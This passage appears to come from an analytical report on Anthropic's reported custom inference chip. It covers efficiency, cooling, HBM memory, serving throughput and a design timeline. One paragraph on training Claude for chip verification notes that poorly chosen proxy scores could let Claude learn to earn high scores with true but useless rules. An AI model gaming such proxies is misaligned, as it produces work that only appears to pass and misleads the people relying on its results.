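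AMD's MI455X is the closest match in manufacturing and uses TSMC's 2-nanometre process, according to ServeTheHome. AMD doesn't state its power draw, but it would have to draw about 6,500 watts to be as inefficient in FP8 as the reported chip, far more than any known accelerator package of its size. The two would be much closer in INT8 efficiency, because the MI455X runs that format at only a quarter of its FP8 rate. Anthropic is also a customer for this generation of AMD's chips. James (2026), in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*, reports that the first gigawatt should arrive in the first half of 2027.

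### Why might the figure be so low?

The simplest explanation is that the chip's first version won't be very good. Shan and colleagues wrote that first-generation chips are generally uncompetitive and treated Jalapeño as an exception. Anthropic's chip team is also new. Still, Broadcom has long experience with accelerators, and it is hard to see why Anthropic would approve a target below the efficiency of GPUs it can already rent or buy.

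The figure may also be wrong, or out of date if Anthropic has changed its targets, which TrendForce said it was still defining in July. Estimates can be far off even for announced chips. NAND Research put Rubin's FP8 speed at about 5,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS), less than a third of Nvidia's figure. At 1,300 watts, Anthropic's chip would need about 5,400 TOPS to match Blackwell's efficiency and nearly 10,000 to reach the bottom of the range for Rubin. A cautious target could explain the gap with Blackwell but could hardly explain the larger one with Rubin.

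A different counting rule could close most of the gap. Chip makers normally count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. If Anthropic's engineers counted the pair as one, the chip would reach 8,000 TOPS by the usual count, or 6.2 per watt. The chip could also be faster in FP8 than in INT8, as AMD's is. If it were twice as fast in FP8, it would also reach 6.2 per watt. AMD's ratio of four to one would give 12.3, which is better than any estimate for Rubin and probably too good for a first design. But a source who knew the FP8 rate would probably have passed on that higher number.

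A different reading of the power figure would help the chip less. If the 1,300 watts include voltage converters and network parts outside the package, the package itself would have to use only 960 watts for the chip to match Blackwell's performance per watt, which is possible. To match Rubin's, it would have to use about 410 to 530 watts, leaving most of the power for supporting parts.

The remaining possibility is that the designers chose to give the chip less arithmetic capacity. *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) described the chip as one for inference, where memory often limits speed. In the DeepSeek test, Jalapeño performed about 1,020 trillion operations per second, roughly a quarter of 4,000 trillion. A chip with Anthropic's reported peak might therefore handle a similar load, though it would take longer to process prompts,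 which need bursts of fast arithmetic.

Other companies have made similar choices. StorageReview reported that Google designed the TPU 8i to keep a model's working data on the chip and shorten the delay for each token. Its peak 4-bit speed is lower than that of Google's training chip. Tom's Hardware put the raw speed of Nvidia's and AMD's newest GPUs at roughly three times that of Google's chips and thought Google chose HBM3E memory to reduce cost. In the table, 4,000 TOPS looks ordinary beside Ironwood and Trainium3.

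The 1,300 watts are harder to explain this way, because a chip that does less arithmetic should also need less power. Reading data from high-bandwidth memory takes very roughly 4 picojoules per bit, or about 260 watts at 8 terabytes per second, the speed of Blackwell Ultra's memory. That leaves more than 1,000 watts for everything else. Jalapeño is also an inference chip and has faster memory than Blackwell Ultra, yet OpenAI rates it at 700 watts. If Jalapeño's 8-bit speed is a third to a half of its 4-bit speed, as on the Nvidia and AMD GPUs in the table, it does 6.4 to 9.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt.

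A focus on memory could therefore explain the chip's modest speed, but probably not why it would also use so much power. The most likely explanation for the combination seems to be that a figure is incomplete or wrong. Knowing the chip's FP8 rate would resolve much of the uncertainty, but nobody has reported it.

### Cooling and powering 1,300 watts

At 1,300 watts, the chip would be among the highest-power accelerators now in use. Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs* describes two versions of one AMD design. Wccftech gives 1,000 watts for the air-cooled MI350X and 1,400 for the liquid-cooled MI355X. Anthropic's chip would be closer to the MI355X and would almost certainly need liquid cooling, as the MI455X and Google's recent TPUs do.

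One reason is that the heat comes from a small area. The number and size of the processor dies in Anthropic's chip are unknown. If two dies of the largest size a standard lithography machine can print, about 8.6 square centimetres each, produced all the heat, they would give off about 75 watts per square centimetre. That is roughly ten times as much per square centimetre as a large electric hob ring at full power.

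In a liquid-cooled server, a metal plate with fine channels sits on the package and coolant flows through it. The flow that the chip needs depends on how much the coolant may warm up on the way:

flow = power ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise)

Water takes about 4,186 joules to warm one kilogram by one degree Celsius. For a rise of 10 degrees:

1,300 ÷ (4,186 × 10) ≈ 0.031 kilograms per second

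Removing 1,300 watts with water that warms by 10 degrees takes about 1.9 litres per minute, less than a kitchen tap delivers. If the water may warm by only 5 degrees, the flow doubles to 3.7 litres per minute. Air holds far less heat per litre, so cooling each chip with the same 10-degree rise would take about 6,750 litres of air per minute. This is why fans become loud, bulky and expensive to run at this power.

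No one has reported how many of Anthropic's chips would go in a rack, but 72 of them, the number of GPUs in Nvidia's large racks, would give off about 94 kilowatts of heat and need about 135 litres of cooling water per minute. The rack's other parts would add to both figures.

The coolant can be warm. Nvidia specifies an inlet temperature of 45 °C for its Rubin rack, which lets a data centre in most climates shed the heat to outside air without refrigeration. But warmer water leaves less margin. With a 10-degree rise, water that enters at 45 °C leaves at 55 °C and averages 50 °C in the plate. If the silicon must stay below 85 °C, the temperature difference across the layers between it and the water must stay below 35 degrees while 1,300 watts pass through them. Slightly uneven contact between the package and the plate could use up much of that margin.

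Supplying the power is difficult because the processor runs at a very low voltage. At 0.75 volts, which is typical for a modern chip, 1,000 watts requires a current of about 1,330 amps, as much as 83 household circuits of 16 amps can carry. The heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so even a resistance of one ten-thousandth of an ohm would waste nearly 180 watts. Servers therefore carry power most of the way at a higher voltage, often around 48 volts, at which 1,000 watts requires only 21 amps. Converters beside or beneath the chip package then lower the voltage.

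Power demand can also swing when many chips start or finish a step of work at once. Nvidia's GB300 racks store energy to smooth these swings during training, and can deliberately burn energy when demand drops.

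## What could the chip's memory hold, and how fast could it serve a model?

If the October reports are right about the memory, one Anthropic chip could hold a model of about 100 billion weights and a few hundred short conversations. It could generate at most about 80 tokens per second for a single user, and fewer per user when serving many at once. A larger model would need several chips. These estimates depend on the speed of the memory, which none of the reports gives.

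### Eight stacks of memory

Micron's *High-bandwidth memory* lists HBM3E stacks in two sizes, 24 gigabytes with eight layers and 36 gigabytes with twelve. Eight stacks of the same size would hold either 192 or 288 gigabytes, the two capacities in the October reports, so the chip probably has eight stacks. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists the same number for Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin GPUs.

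The figure of eight stacks is an inference, because nobody has reported the number. Ma and Patterson also list HBM3E stacks of up to 48 gigabytes, and four of those would make 192 gigabytes. But eight is the only number that gives both capacities without adding or removing stacks.

Design & Reuse mentions 288 gigabytes only as a possibility if the design allows it, but Samsung (2024) says its 12-layer stack is no taller than an 8-layer one, so switching from 8 layers to 12 should hardly change the package. The obstacle could be heat or price rather than height.

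A stack's speed is the number of its data connections, or pins, multiplied by the speed of each. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 pins. At 9.2 gigabits per second per pin, the minimum Micron advertises, it delivers about 1.18 terabytes per second. Samsung lists up to 1.28 terabytes per second for its own stack. Eight stacks would deliver 9.4 to 10.2 terabytes per second at their full rating.

The actual bandwidth would probably be lower. AnandTech's *Samsung Launches 12-Hi 36GB HBM3E Memory Stacks with 10 GT/s Speed* noted that processor developers tend to run such memory below its rating to save power and improve stability. Blackwell Ultra's memory runs at 8 terabytes per second, or about 7.8 gigabits per second per pin with eight stacks. The calculations below use 8 terabytes per second for Anthropic's chip too. At the full rating, the chip would be up to 28 percent faster wherever memory bandwidth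 is the limit.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for every token in the prompt, so prefill speed usually depends on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the speed usually depends on how fast the chip can read from memory, because it must fetch the weights again for each token.

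Operators often run the two phases on different servers, according to Ma and Patterson. Anthropic uses several suppliers' chips, so it could in principle process long prompts on faster GPUs and generate the answers on its own chip, but no one has reported such a plan.

To find out which limit applies, engineers work out a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory. The roofline formula then gives the highest speed the chip can reach:

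attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The two limits are equal at a balance point, which for the reported chip would be:

4,000 trillion operations per second ÷ 8 trillion bytes per second = 500 operations per byte

A program that performs fewer than 500 operations per byte leaves some of the arithmetic units idle. That balance point is high compared with the 20 in an example from *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), which deals with running models on ordinary processors. Accelerators have high balance points because their arithmetic has improved faster than their memory. According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold.

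Blackwell Ultra's balance point in 8-bit arithmetic is 625, so Anthropic's chip would have slightly more memory speed for each unit of arithmetic, which would suit decode. If the reported 4,000 TOPS is a sparse figure, the balance point of Anthropic's chip would be 250.

### A worked example

A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights of one byte each, using every weight for each token, would need 200 billion operations per token at two operations per weight. This example does not represent Claude, whose size Anthropic has not published.

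With one user, the chip reads 100 gigabytes and performs 200 billion operations for each token, or two operations per byte. The roofline formula gives a speed of 8 trillion bytes per second × 2 operations per byte = 16 trillion operations per second, which is 0.4 percent of the chip's peak. Dividing the bandwidth by the model's size gives the equivalent speed in tokens, 8,000 gigabytes per second ÷ 100 gigabytes = 80 tokens per second. Two operations per byte is normal for single-token decode; *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a range of roughly one to two.

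Operators raise the intensity by batching many users' requests, so that each reading of the weights serves the whole batch. With 250 users, the chip performs 500 operations for each byte of weights and reaches its balance point.

| Users in the batch | Operations per byte | Speed reached (TOPS) | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 80 | 80 |
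| 25 | 50 | 400 | 2,000 | 80 |
| 250 | 500 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 80 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 40 |

Up to 250 users, adding another barely slows the others. Beyond that, total output stays at 20,000 tokens per second, so everyone's answer slows down. Eighty tokens per second is much faster than anyone reads, but it can feel slow when a model reasons at length before answering. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning would take just over two minutes. Operators can speed this up by having a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check all the predictions in one step.

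Prefill is much quicker. A prompt of 10,000 tokens needs 2,000 trillion operations, which the chip could perform in half a second at its peak. The chip reads the weights only once for the whole prompt, so it performs about 20,000 operations per byte, far above the balance point. The chip's modest arithmetic speed would therefore matter most during prefill. Nvidia's Rubin could process the same prompt in about 0.11 seconds at its FP8 peak.

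### The memory that conversations need

The batch of 250 leaves out something else that the chip has to read. For every token in a conversation, each layer of the model produces two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which the attention step uses again for every later token. The chip stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The size of the cache is:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

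Llama-3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, has 80 layers, each with eight key-value heads (parallel parts of the attention step) of 128 numbers. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that the model's cache takes 327,680 bytes per token with 16-bit numbers, or 42 gigabytes for a conversation of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. With 8-bit numbers, it would take half as much.

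Suppose the hypothetical model has the same cache in 8-bit form. After storing 100 gigabytes of weights, the smaller version of Anthropic's chip has 92 gigabytes left, enough for about 560,000 tokens of conversation, or about 2,200 for each of 250 users. The larger version has 188 gigabytes left, enough for about 4,600 tokens per user, so 50% more memory about doubles the room for conversations. Even so, the larger version could hold only eight conversations of 128,000 tokens, and the smaller version four.

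Reading the cache also slows the chip down, and batching doesn't reduce that reading because each user has a different cache. Each extra user adds 50 microseconds of arithmetic to a step (200 billion operations at 4,000 trillion per second), plus the time to read that user's cache. At 1,000 tokens per conversation, reading the cache takes about 20 microseconds, which raises the batch needed to reach the arithmetic limit from 250 to about 420. Beyond about 2,400 tokens, reading each user's cache takes longer than the arithmetic, so the chip never reaches its arithmetic limit, however large the batch. Singh finds the same pattern on existing GPUs.

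*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) calculates the shortest possible time for a step with a single user by dividing the size of the weights and cache by the memory's advertised speed. One user with a conversation of 128,000 tokens would get at most 66 tokens per second instead of 80. With eight such users, the chip would have to read 268 gigabytes per step, and each user would get about 30 tokens per second, for a total of about 240, compared with 20,000 in the table.

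Model designers can shrink the cache considerably. Singh's examples range from 0.82 megabytes per token for Llama-2-13B, an older and much smaller model than Llama-3-70B, to 0.07 for DeepSeek-V2, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values. Operators can also keep a single copy of text that many users share, such as the standing instructions at the start of every conversation. Anthropic says it wants to design its chips and models together, which could help here because a model with a small cache would make much better use of the reported chip.

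### Why many chips must work together

Many large models would not fit on one chip. They often use a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into separate groups of weights (the experts) and uses only a few for each token. This reduces arithmetic but not storage, since the next token may need any of the experts.

Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte weights and uses 100 billion of them per token. Storing the weights would take six chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or four with 288. Eight chips would leave 536 gigabytes for conversations with the smaller memory, or 1,304 with the larger.

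Linking chips also makes each answer faster, because they can read different parts of the model at the same time. If eight chips share the work evenly, each reads 12.5 gigabytes per token for a single user, which takes about 1.6 milliseconds. That would allow 640 tokens per second, but the chips must also exchange their partial results. If the model has 80 layers and the chips exchange results twice per layer, with a 5-microsecond delay each time, the exchanges add 0.8 milliseconds per token and the speed falls to about 420 tokens per second. The messages are small, so Ma and Patterson argue that cutting this delay matters more than sending more data per second. None of the October reports describes the chip's network connections.

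Mixture of experts also makes batching harder. If each token uses a tenth of the weights, only about 25 tokens in a batch of 250 users will use any given weight. The operator would need about 2,500 users to reach the balance point, before counting their caches. A popular service can fill a batch that large, but it needs enough linked memory to hold all the users' conversations.

### Why HBM3E?

Some of the chip's rivals have already moved to the next generation of memory, HBM4. Ma and Patterson list it for Nvidia's Rubin. AMD chose Samsung as its main HBM4 supplier for the MI455X, according to HotHardware's *AMD Taps Samsung As Primary HBM4 Partner For Instinct MI455X AI GPUs*. HBM4 has 2,048 pins per stack, twice as many as HBM3E. At the industry-standard 8 gigabits per second per pin, eight stacks would deliver about 16 terabytes per second. In February, Samsung began mass production of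 a version that runs at 11.7 gigabits per second per pin, which would raise the total to about 24 terabytes per second (Samsung, 2026).

With HBM4, the hypothetical 100-billion-weight model could write 160 to 240 tokens per second for one user instead of 80. The chip would not hold more data, though, because Samsung's 12-layer HBM4 stacks also come in sizes from 24 to 36 gigabytes.

Anthropic may have chosen HBM3E to save money. Liu (2026), in *Anthropic's reported chip plans with Samsung could ease inference costs*, suggested that the company was putting cheaper inference ahead of top performance, and Tom's Hardware said Google probably used HBM3E because of cost. But cheaper memory doesn't necessarily make tokens cheaper. If an HBM4 stack is twice as fast and costs less than twice as much, it is better value for decode. It would also let each processor serve more users, which would lower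 each user's share of the cost of the rest of the chip.

Supply is another possible reason. Futurum's *Samsung zHBM Stacks Memory on the GPU* estimates that high-bandwidth memory will take nearly a quarter of all DRAM wafer output in 2026, and reports that SK hynix's customers have already contracted for more than half of its 2027–2028 capacity. A first run of 200,000 chips with eight stacks each would need 1.6 million stacks. Anthropic might find the older HBM3E easier to get, and Samsung has experience making it in volume, since AMD names Samsung as its primary HBM3E partner for the MI350X and MI355X. On the other hand, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* forecasts that Broadcom, Anthropic's reported design partner, will rank second to Nvidia in demand for high-bandwidth memory in 2027, and Broadcom's memorandum with Samsung covers HBM4.

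Caution may better explain the choice of HBM3E. Eight HBM4 stacks have 16,384 data pins, compared with 8,192 for eight HBM3E stacks, and the package needs wiring for all of them. A new chip team making a small first run has good reason to choose memory that other companies have already packaged successfully. Switching memory late in the project would also be hard, because the processor's interface circuits must match it.

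The October reports may also be wrong about the memory generation. Eight HBM4 stacks could provide either capacity just as well, so a writer who knew only the capacity could have written HBM3E by mistake. HBM4 would also make the reported 1,300 watts a little less puzzling. Ma and Patterson estimate that an HBM4 stack uses about 40 watts at 1.6 terabytes per second. If power rises in proportion to speed, eight stacks at a combined 24 terabytes per second would use nearly 600 watts, compared with roughly 260 watts for HBM3E at 8 terabytes per second. But nothing in the reports directly suggests HBM4, and HBM3E is a plausible choice for a first chip.

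### The zHBM suggestion

SiliconANGLE speculated that Anthropic might use zHBM, Samsung's technique for stacking memory on the processor, but zHBM does not appear in the October figures.

zHBM is also unlikely to be ready in time. Samsung (2026) presented it on 5 August as a concept model, gave no production date, and compared it with HBM5, which is not yet on sale. In *Samsung unveils zHBM memory chip concept with 8x speed compared to HBM5*, Shaik (2026) expects it only after HBM5 reaches customers, probably beyond 2028. HotHardware warned in *Samsung's zHBM 3D Memory Concept Forecasts 8X Speed Over HBM5* that it may never become a product.

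Heat is the main difficulty. Memory chips hold their data less reliably as they warm up, and in Samsung's concept they would sit on top of the hottest part of the package. Futurum considers drawing about a kilowatt of heat through a stack of memory a serious obstacle. Anthropic's chip would reportedly produce 1,300 watts, though some of that may come from the memory itself. Samsung projects that zHBM would more than halve thermal resistance.

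Other improvements may arrive before zHBM, which Digital Citizen's *Samsung zHBM Roadmap Targets 3D Stacking of HBM Directly on AI Accelerators* places last in a three-phase plan. The plan starts with custom HBM, in which the bottom layer of each stack takes over some of the processor's memory-control work, freeing space on the processor for arithmetic. Samsung expects to send customers the first samples in 2027.

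## How is such a chip designed, and when could this one be running?

Anthropic's chip is unlikely to enter service before about mid-2028, if the July reports were right that detailed design had not yet begun. Even that date assumes the project moves as fast as OpenAI's Jalapeño, which OpenAI believes set a record. At a more typical pace the chip would arrive in 2029, and a serious design fault could delay it until 2030. The October figures don't suggest an earlier date, because a company can have such figures long before it finishes the design.

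### The stages of a chip project

Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for a leading AI accelerator. Manufacturing, testing and installation come after that. The durations below are rough, and they add up to more than a whole project takes because many stages overlap.

| Stage | Rough duration | What Broadcom usually supplies | What the customer keeps |
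|---|---|---|---|
| Workload analysis | 2–6 months | Little | Models, usage data and targets |
| Architecture | 3–9 months | Advice on size, power and cost | The main decisions |
| Logic design | 6–12 months | Ready-made interface circuits | The arithmetic core |
| Verification | 9–15 months | Checks of its own circuits and the layout | Checks of the core |
| Physical layout | 6–12 months | Most of the work | Review |
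| Tape-out | A few weeks | Final checks and delivery to the foundry | Approval |
| First silicon | 4–6 months | Management of the foundry and packager | Preparation of software |
| Testing and correction | 3–12 months | Test programs and fault-finding | Trials with real models |
| Volume production | 4–6 months for the first large batch | Orders, testing and delivery | Purchase commitments |
| Installation | 1–3 months | Network chips, sometimes whole racks | Data-centre space and software |

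In logic design, engineers write code that describes what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. Layout software then turns the code into transistors and wires, and every signal has to reach its destination before the next tick. At 1.7 gigahertz, ticks are 0.59 nanoseconds apart. If one signal takes 0.62 nanoseconds, the engineers have to shorten its path or slow the whole chip to about 1.6 gigahertz. Shortening one path may lengthen another, so they repeat the process many times.

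Google's TPUs are the best-known example of how a customer and Broadcom divide this work. Google designs the architecture and core logic, while Broadcom produces the layout, adds the high-speed connections and delivers finished chips. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* describes Broadcom as developing and supplying the TPUs, along with networking parts. In April Google extended the arrangement to 2031, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026).

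Futurum Group reports that Broadcom developed much of its advanced packaging over a decade of TPU projects. A new customer therefore doesn't have to work out from scratch how to join a large processor to its memory.

### What do Jalapeño's nine months cover?

OpenAI brought in Broadcom in 2024, according to The Information. Shan and colleagues date the start of design work to the middle of that year and the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months after the first hires. OpenAI counts its nine months from "initial design to manufacturing tape-out", so initial design must have begun around February 2025. OpenAI hasn't said what its team did before then, but hiring, studying workloads and choosing an architecture could easily have filled the time.

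The project may have started even earlier. Clive Chan, the second person OpenAI hired for its chip programme, left in June 2026 after about 2.4 years at the company, according to Pulse 2.0, so he would have joined around January 2024. If he worked on chips from the start, OpenAI began building its team almost two years before the tape-out. Measured from then, Jalapeño took about as long as a fast conventional project.

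OpenAI had only engineering samples when it published its announcement in June 2026, so the opening summary exaggerates when it describes the nine months as the time from design "to production". Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that OpenAI had spent three months testing real chips, so the first chips probably came back from manufacturing around May, six months after the tape-out. By late August, a revised version was already at the foundry, and the designers expected it to do about 25 percent more work per watt.

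The month before the tape-out, OpenAI (2025) announced that Broadcom would start installing racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. In June, Axios reported that Broadcom expected Microsoft and other partners to start using the first chips before the end of 2026, though OpenAI did not expect large volumes until 2027. Shan and colleagues expect most of that volume near the end of 2027. If the first chips enter service in December 2026, Jalapeño will have taken about 22 months from initial design to first use, including 13 months after the tape-out.

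AI did speed up some of the work. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, said his engineers start hundreds of AI agents that work overnight on verification, signal timing and chip area. The agents read the design tools' logs, look for the cause of a failure, change the settings and try again. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI also credits AI with shrinking the chip's matrix circuits by 10 percent.

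No one has published an estimate of how many months the agents saved. Futurum Group doubts that other companies could easily match the nine months, because OpenAI also had detailed knowledge of its own workloads and a partner with packaging and networking technology ready to use.

### Anthropic's chip team

Anthropic has hired people from both projects. Chan announced his move from OpenAI on 6 June. He had written of his old colleagues that he didn't think there was a better chip design team anywhere, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic poaches OpenAI's second-ever chip engineer as both companies race toward IPOs*. Anthropic has also hired Amir Salek, who ran Google's TPU business until 2022 and delivered the first seven generations of the chip, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware*.

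The rest of the team was still small in August. In a job advertisement dated 9 August, Anthropic (2026) sought engineers in eight fields, from logic design to packaging, and told applicants that a few people would cover a large area. In *Technical Program Manager, Silicon*, an advertisement for someone to run the schedule, Anthropic warns that there is "no process to inherit" and says it has decided to take "design authority" over its hardware while relying heavily on outside partners.

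The advertisements suggest a division of work much like Google's. Anthropic's engineers would write the logic and regularly hand new versions to an outside design company. They would also make trial layouts of the most critical circuits themselves, to find out early whether a design was too big, too slow or used too much power. Design & Reuse describes a larger role for Broadcom, perhaps because Broadcom is doing more of the work on the first chip while Anthropic hires.

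Anthropic wants its chip engineers to work closely with the people who build and run its models. For example, if the chip's matrix circuits process numbers in blocks of 128, a model whose tables are 160 numbers wide would need two blocks for each row and fill only 62.5 percent of the space. If the two teams talk early enough, the model's designers can choose a width of 128 or 256, or the chip's designers can choose smaller blocks. But the chip engineers have to make such choices about two years before the chip runs its first model. Anthropic still has to guess what its models will look like by then, though it has a better idea than an outside supplier would.

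### Teaching Claude to check a circuit

Anthropic also wants Claude to design and check chips. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts scored tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A job Anthropic posted on 13 July, *Research Engineer, Chip Design RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), involves building such tasks for writing chip logic, verifying it and improving its physical layout. The job is in the group that trains Claude to write code, so Anthropic may want Claude to have these skills for its customers' sake as well as for its own chip.

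One of the methods Claude would learn is formal verification, in which a tool usually proves something about all combinations of operating conditions at once. SiliconANGLE described it as simulating every combination, but formal tools don't usually run them one by one.

Take a circuit that should return the absolute value of an 8-bit whole number, so that 5 and −5 both give 5. When the input is negative, the circuit flips every bit and adds one, the standard way to change a number's sign in binary. For example, −5 is 11111011. Flipping the bits gives 00000100, and adding one gives 00000101, which is 5. The engineer wants to be sure that the output is never negative.

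The circuit breaks the rule for one input, −128, because INT8 stops at 127 and can't represent 128. Flipping the bits of −128, which is 10000000 in binary, gives 01111111, and adding one gives 10000000 again. A hundred random tests would miss this input about two times in three. In a 32-bit version, only one input in 4.3 billion fails, so even a million random tests would almost certainly miss it.

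A formal tool treats each input bit as an unknown and turns the circuit and the rule into a logic problem. Negative numbers start with a 1 in binary, so the tool looks for a negative input that produces an output starting with 1:

1. The input starts with 1, so after the flip the first bit is 0.
2. Adding one can turn that 0 into a 1 only if the other seven bits are all 1.
3. Those seven bits must have been 0 before the flip, so the input is 10000000.

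The tool reports −128 as a counterexample. The engineer can then make the circuit return 127 for that input and run the tool again. This time it finds no counterexample, which proves the rule for every input. The same three steps work for 32 bits.

Formal verification tools work poorly on large circuits, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states a circuit can be in. They also check only the rules that someone has written down. Engineers therefore use simulation too, and later load the design into an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can imitate other chips. One sample project in Anthropic's August advertisement is to decide where formal verification is worth the effort.

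The method suits reinforcement learning because the tool can score an attempt without a human judge. But chip-design tools can take hours to run, and a model may need thousands of attempts. The July advertisement mentions this problem and the need for quicker substitute scores. If the substitutes are poorly chosen, Claude could learn to earn high scores with rules that are true but useless.

### The software for a new chip

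Claude can't run on a new chip until engineers have written software for it. The largest job is usually writing kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication and attention. A kernel that is fast on a TPU may be slow on another chip, or not run at all, because the chips move data differently. Engineers also need a compiler, which translates their code into the chip's instructions, and a serving system that distributes users' requests among thousands of chips.

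Some of OpenAI's kernels for Jalapeño run to about 3,000 lines, according to Shan and colleagues. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to write many of them, and tested them on a simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5 percent. Such a simulator lets programmers start work before the chips come back from the foundry. Once OpenAI had real chips, it took less than two weeks to more than double their output in some settings.

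Shan and colleagues consider this software proven, while TechInsights calls its maturity a weak point. They may be using different standards, since a chip can run a few test models quickly without being ready to serve millions of people around the clock.

Anthropic has an advantage here because Claude already runs on TPUs, GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic's *Engineering Manager, Accelerator Platform* describes a team that takes each new chip from the first samples to regular service, and keeps the rest of the company from having to deal with the differences between chips. Adding another chip would be familiar work for this team, but it has so far relied on software tools from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Anthropic and its partners would have to supply equivalent tools for Anthropic's own chip.

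### Which stage would produce the October figures?

According to TrendForce, Anthropic was still defining the chip's purpose and performance in July and had not started detailed design. Three months later, the press reported figures for its speed, power, memory and quantity. Such figures can exist before detailed design begins, because a customer sets all of them as targets during the architecture stage.

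A speed target doesn't require a layout, only a planned number of arithmetic units and a clock speed. At Jalapeño's 1.7 gigahertz, for example, and with two operations per unit at each tick, 4,000 TOPS would take about 1.2 million units:

4,000 trillion ÷ (1.7 billion × 2) ≈ 1.2 million

The power figure could be a limit set by the planned cooling system, and the quantity could be a number Anthropic gave Samsung or Broadcom to get a price quote. If so, quite a few people at suppliers would have seen the figures, which might explain the leak.

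The round numbers and the undecided memory size are also signs of this early stage. Measurements from real chips would be less round, and even those can change. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that OpenAI plans to raise Jalapeño's clock speed from 1.7 to 1.8 gigahertz, which would increase its peak performance by about 6 percent.

The speed is also a believable target for an inference chip. Jalapeño's 8-bit peak is 3,400 trillion operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about 4.9 trillion per watt, well above the 3.1 trillion reported for Anthropic's chip, even though Jalapeño's 8-bit peak is only a quarter of its 4-bit peak, a lower ratio than on Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs.

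The August job advertisement is harder to reconcile with the October figures. One of its sample projects is to specify the chip's arithmetic circuits and defend the choice of number formats against alternatives, so Anthropic apparently still considered the formats open to debate. Two months later, the press quoted a speed in INT8. Anthropic may have made a provisional choice in between, or the advertisement may describe a later chip.

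The choice of foundry also affects when detailed design can start, because engineers have to follow that foundry's rules for transistors and wires and can't simply move a finished layout to another foundry. In late July, TrendForce's *TSMC Scales 2nm Capacity as Samsung Wins Major AI Chip Deal* (2026) cited a Korean report that Anthropic had signed a memorandum of understanding with Samsung covering the design, manufacture and packaging of 2-nanometre chips. If the report is correct, engineers could have begun working with Samsung's rules over the summer without a final order.

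### An early date and a late one

The early case assumes that detailed design began in August 2026 and that every later step takes as long as it did for Jalapeño: nine months to tape-out, then six to the first chips and seven to first service. The late case assumes that work began in October with the reported targets and takes 24 months to reach tape-out. It also allows nine months to fix one serious fault and make new chips.

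| Step | Early case | Late case |
|---|---|---|
| Design begins | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Tape-out | May 2027 | October 2028 |
| First chips | November 2027 | April 2029 |
| Corrected chips | Not needed | January 2030 |
| First service | June 2028 | August 2030 |

If work began in October, reached tape-out 18 months later and produced a chip with no serious fault, the chip would enter service in May 2029. This seems a more realistic guess than either extreme, though an experienced team with good AI tools could finish sooner.

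The early case requires a lot to go right. OpenAI had been building its team for at least seven months before its nine months began, while Anthropic was still advertising for most of its engineers in August. Broadcom also has more experience with TSMC, which makes Jalapeño, than with Samsung, and would have to adapt some of its ready-made circuits to Samsung's process. But TrendForce cited a report that working with Samsung should shorten Broadcom's development cycles, because Samsung can adjust the processor and memory to suit each other.

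Better AI tools would have a limited effect on the schedule. If Claude halved the nine months of design, the early date would move only from June to about the end of January 2028, because the 13 months after tape-out would remain. A wafer goes through many hundreds of manufacturing steps, and software can't speed them up much. Starting earlier wouldn't change the date much either. If Broadcom had quietly begun in April 2026, when Reuters first reported Anthropic's interest in making chips, and had kept to Jalapeño's pace, the chip would first enter service in February 2028.

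These dates can be compared with those for Tesla's AI6 chip, which Samsung will also make on a 2-nanometre process. When the companies announced the deal in July 2025, TrendForce expected design to mass production to take at least one to two years and doubted that the deal would produce results before 2028, according to DQIndia's *Samsung to produce Tesla’s AI6 chips, escalating 2nm race with TSMC*. Parameter reported that a Samsung executive has since said mass production will start in the second half of 2027, which would be 24 to 29 months after the deal. The same interval from October 2026 would put mass production of Anthropic's chip between October 2028 and March 2029. Anthropic could take longer, since Tesla had already designed several chips before AI6.

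Only a small part of the 200,000 chips would probably be running at first. Most of the Jalapeño chips should arrive about a year after the first ones enter service. If Anthropic's chips follow a similar schedule, most would arrive around mid-2029 even in the early case. HBM3E would be old memory by then. Either Anthropic's project is further along than the July reports suggested, the company is willing to use older memory in a first chip, or the memory will change before the design is finished.

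## Why Samsung, and could it make 200,000 working chips?

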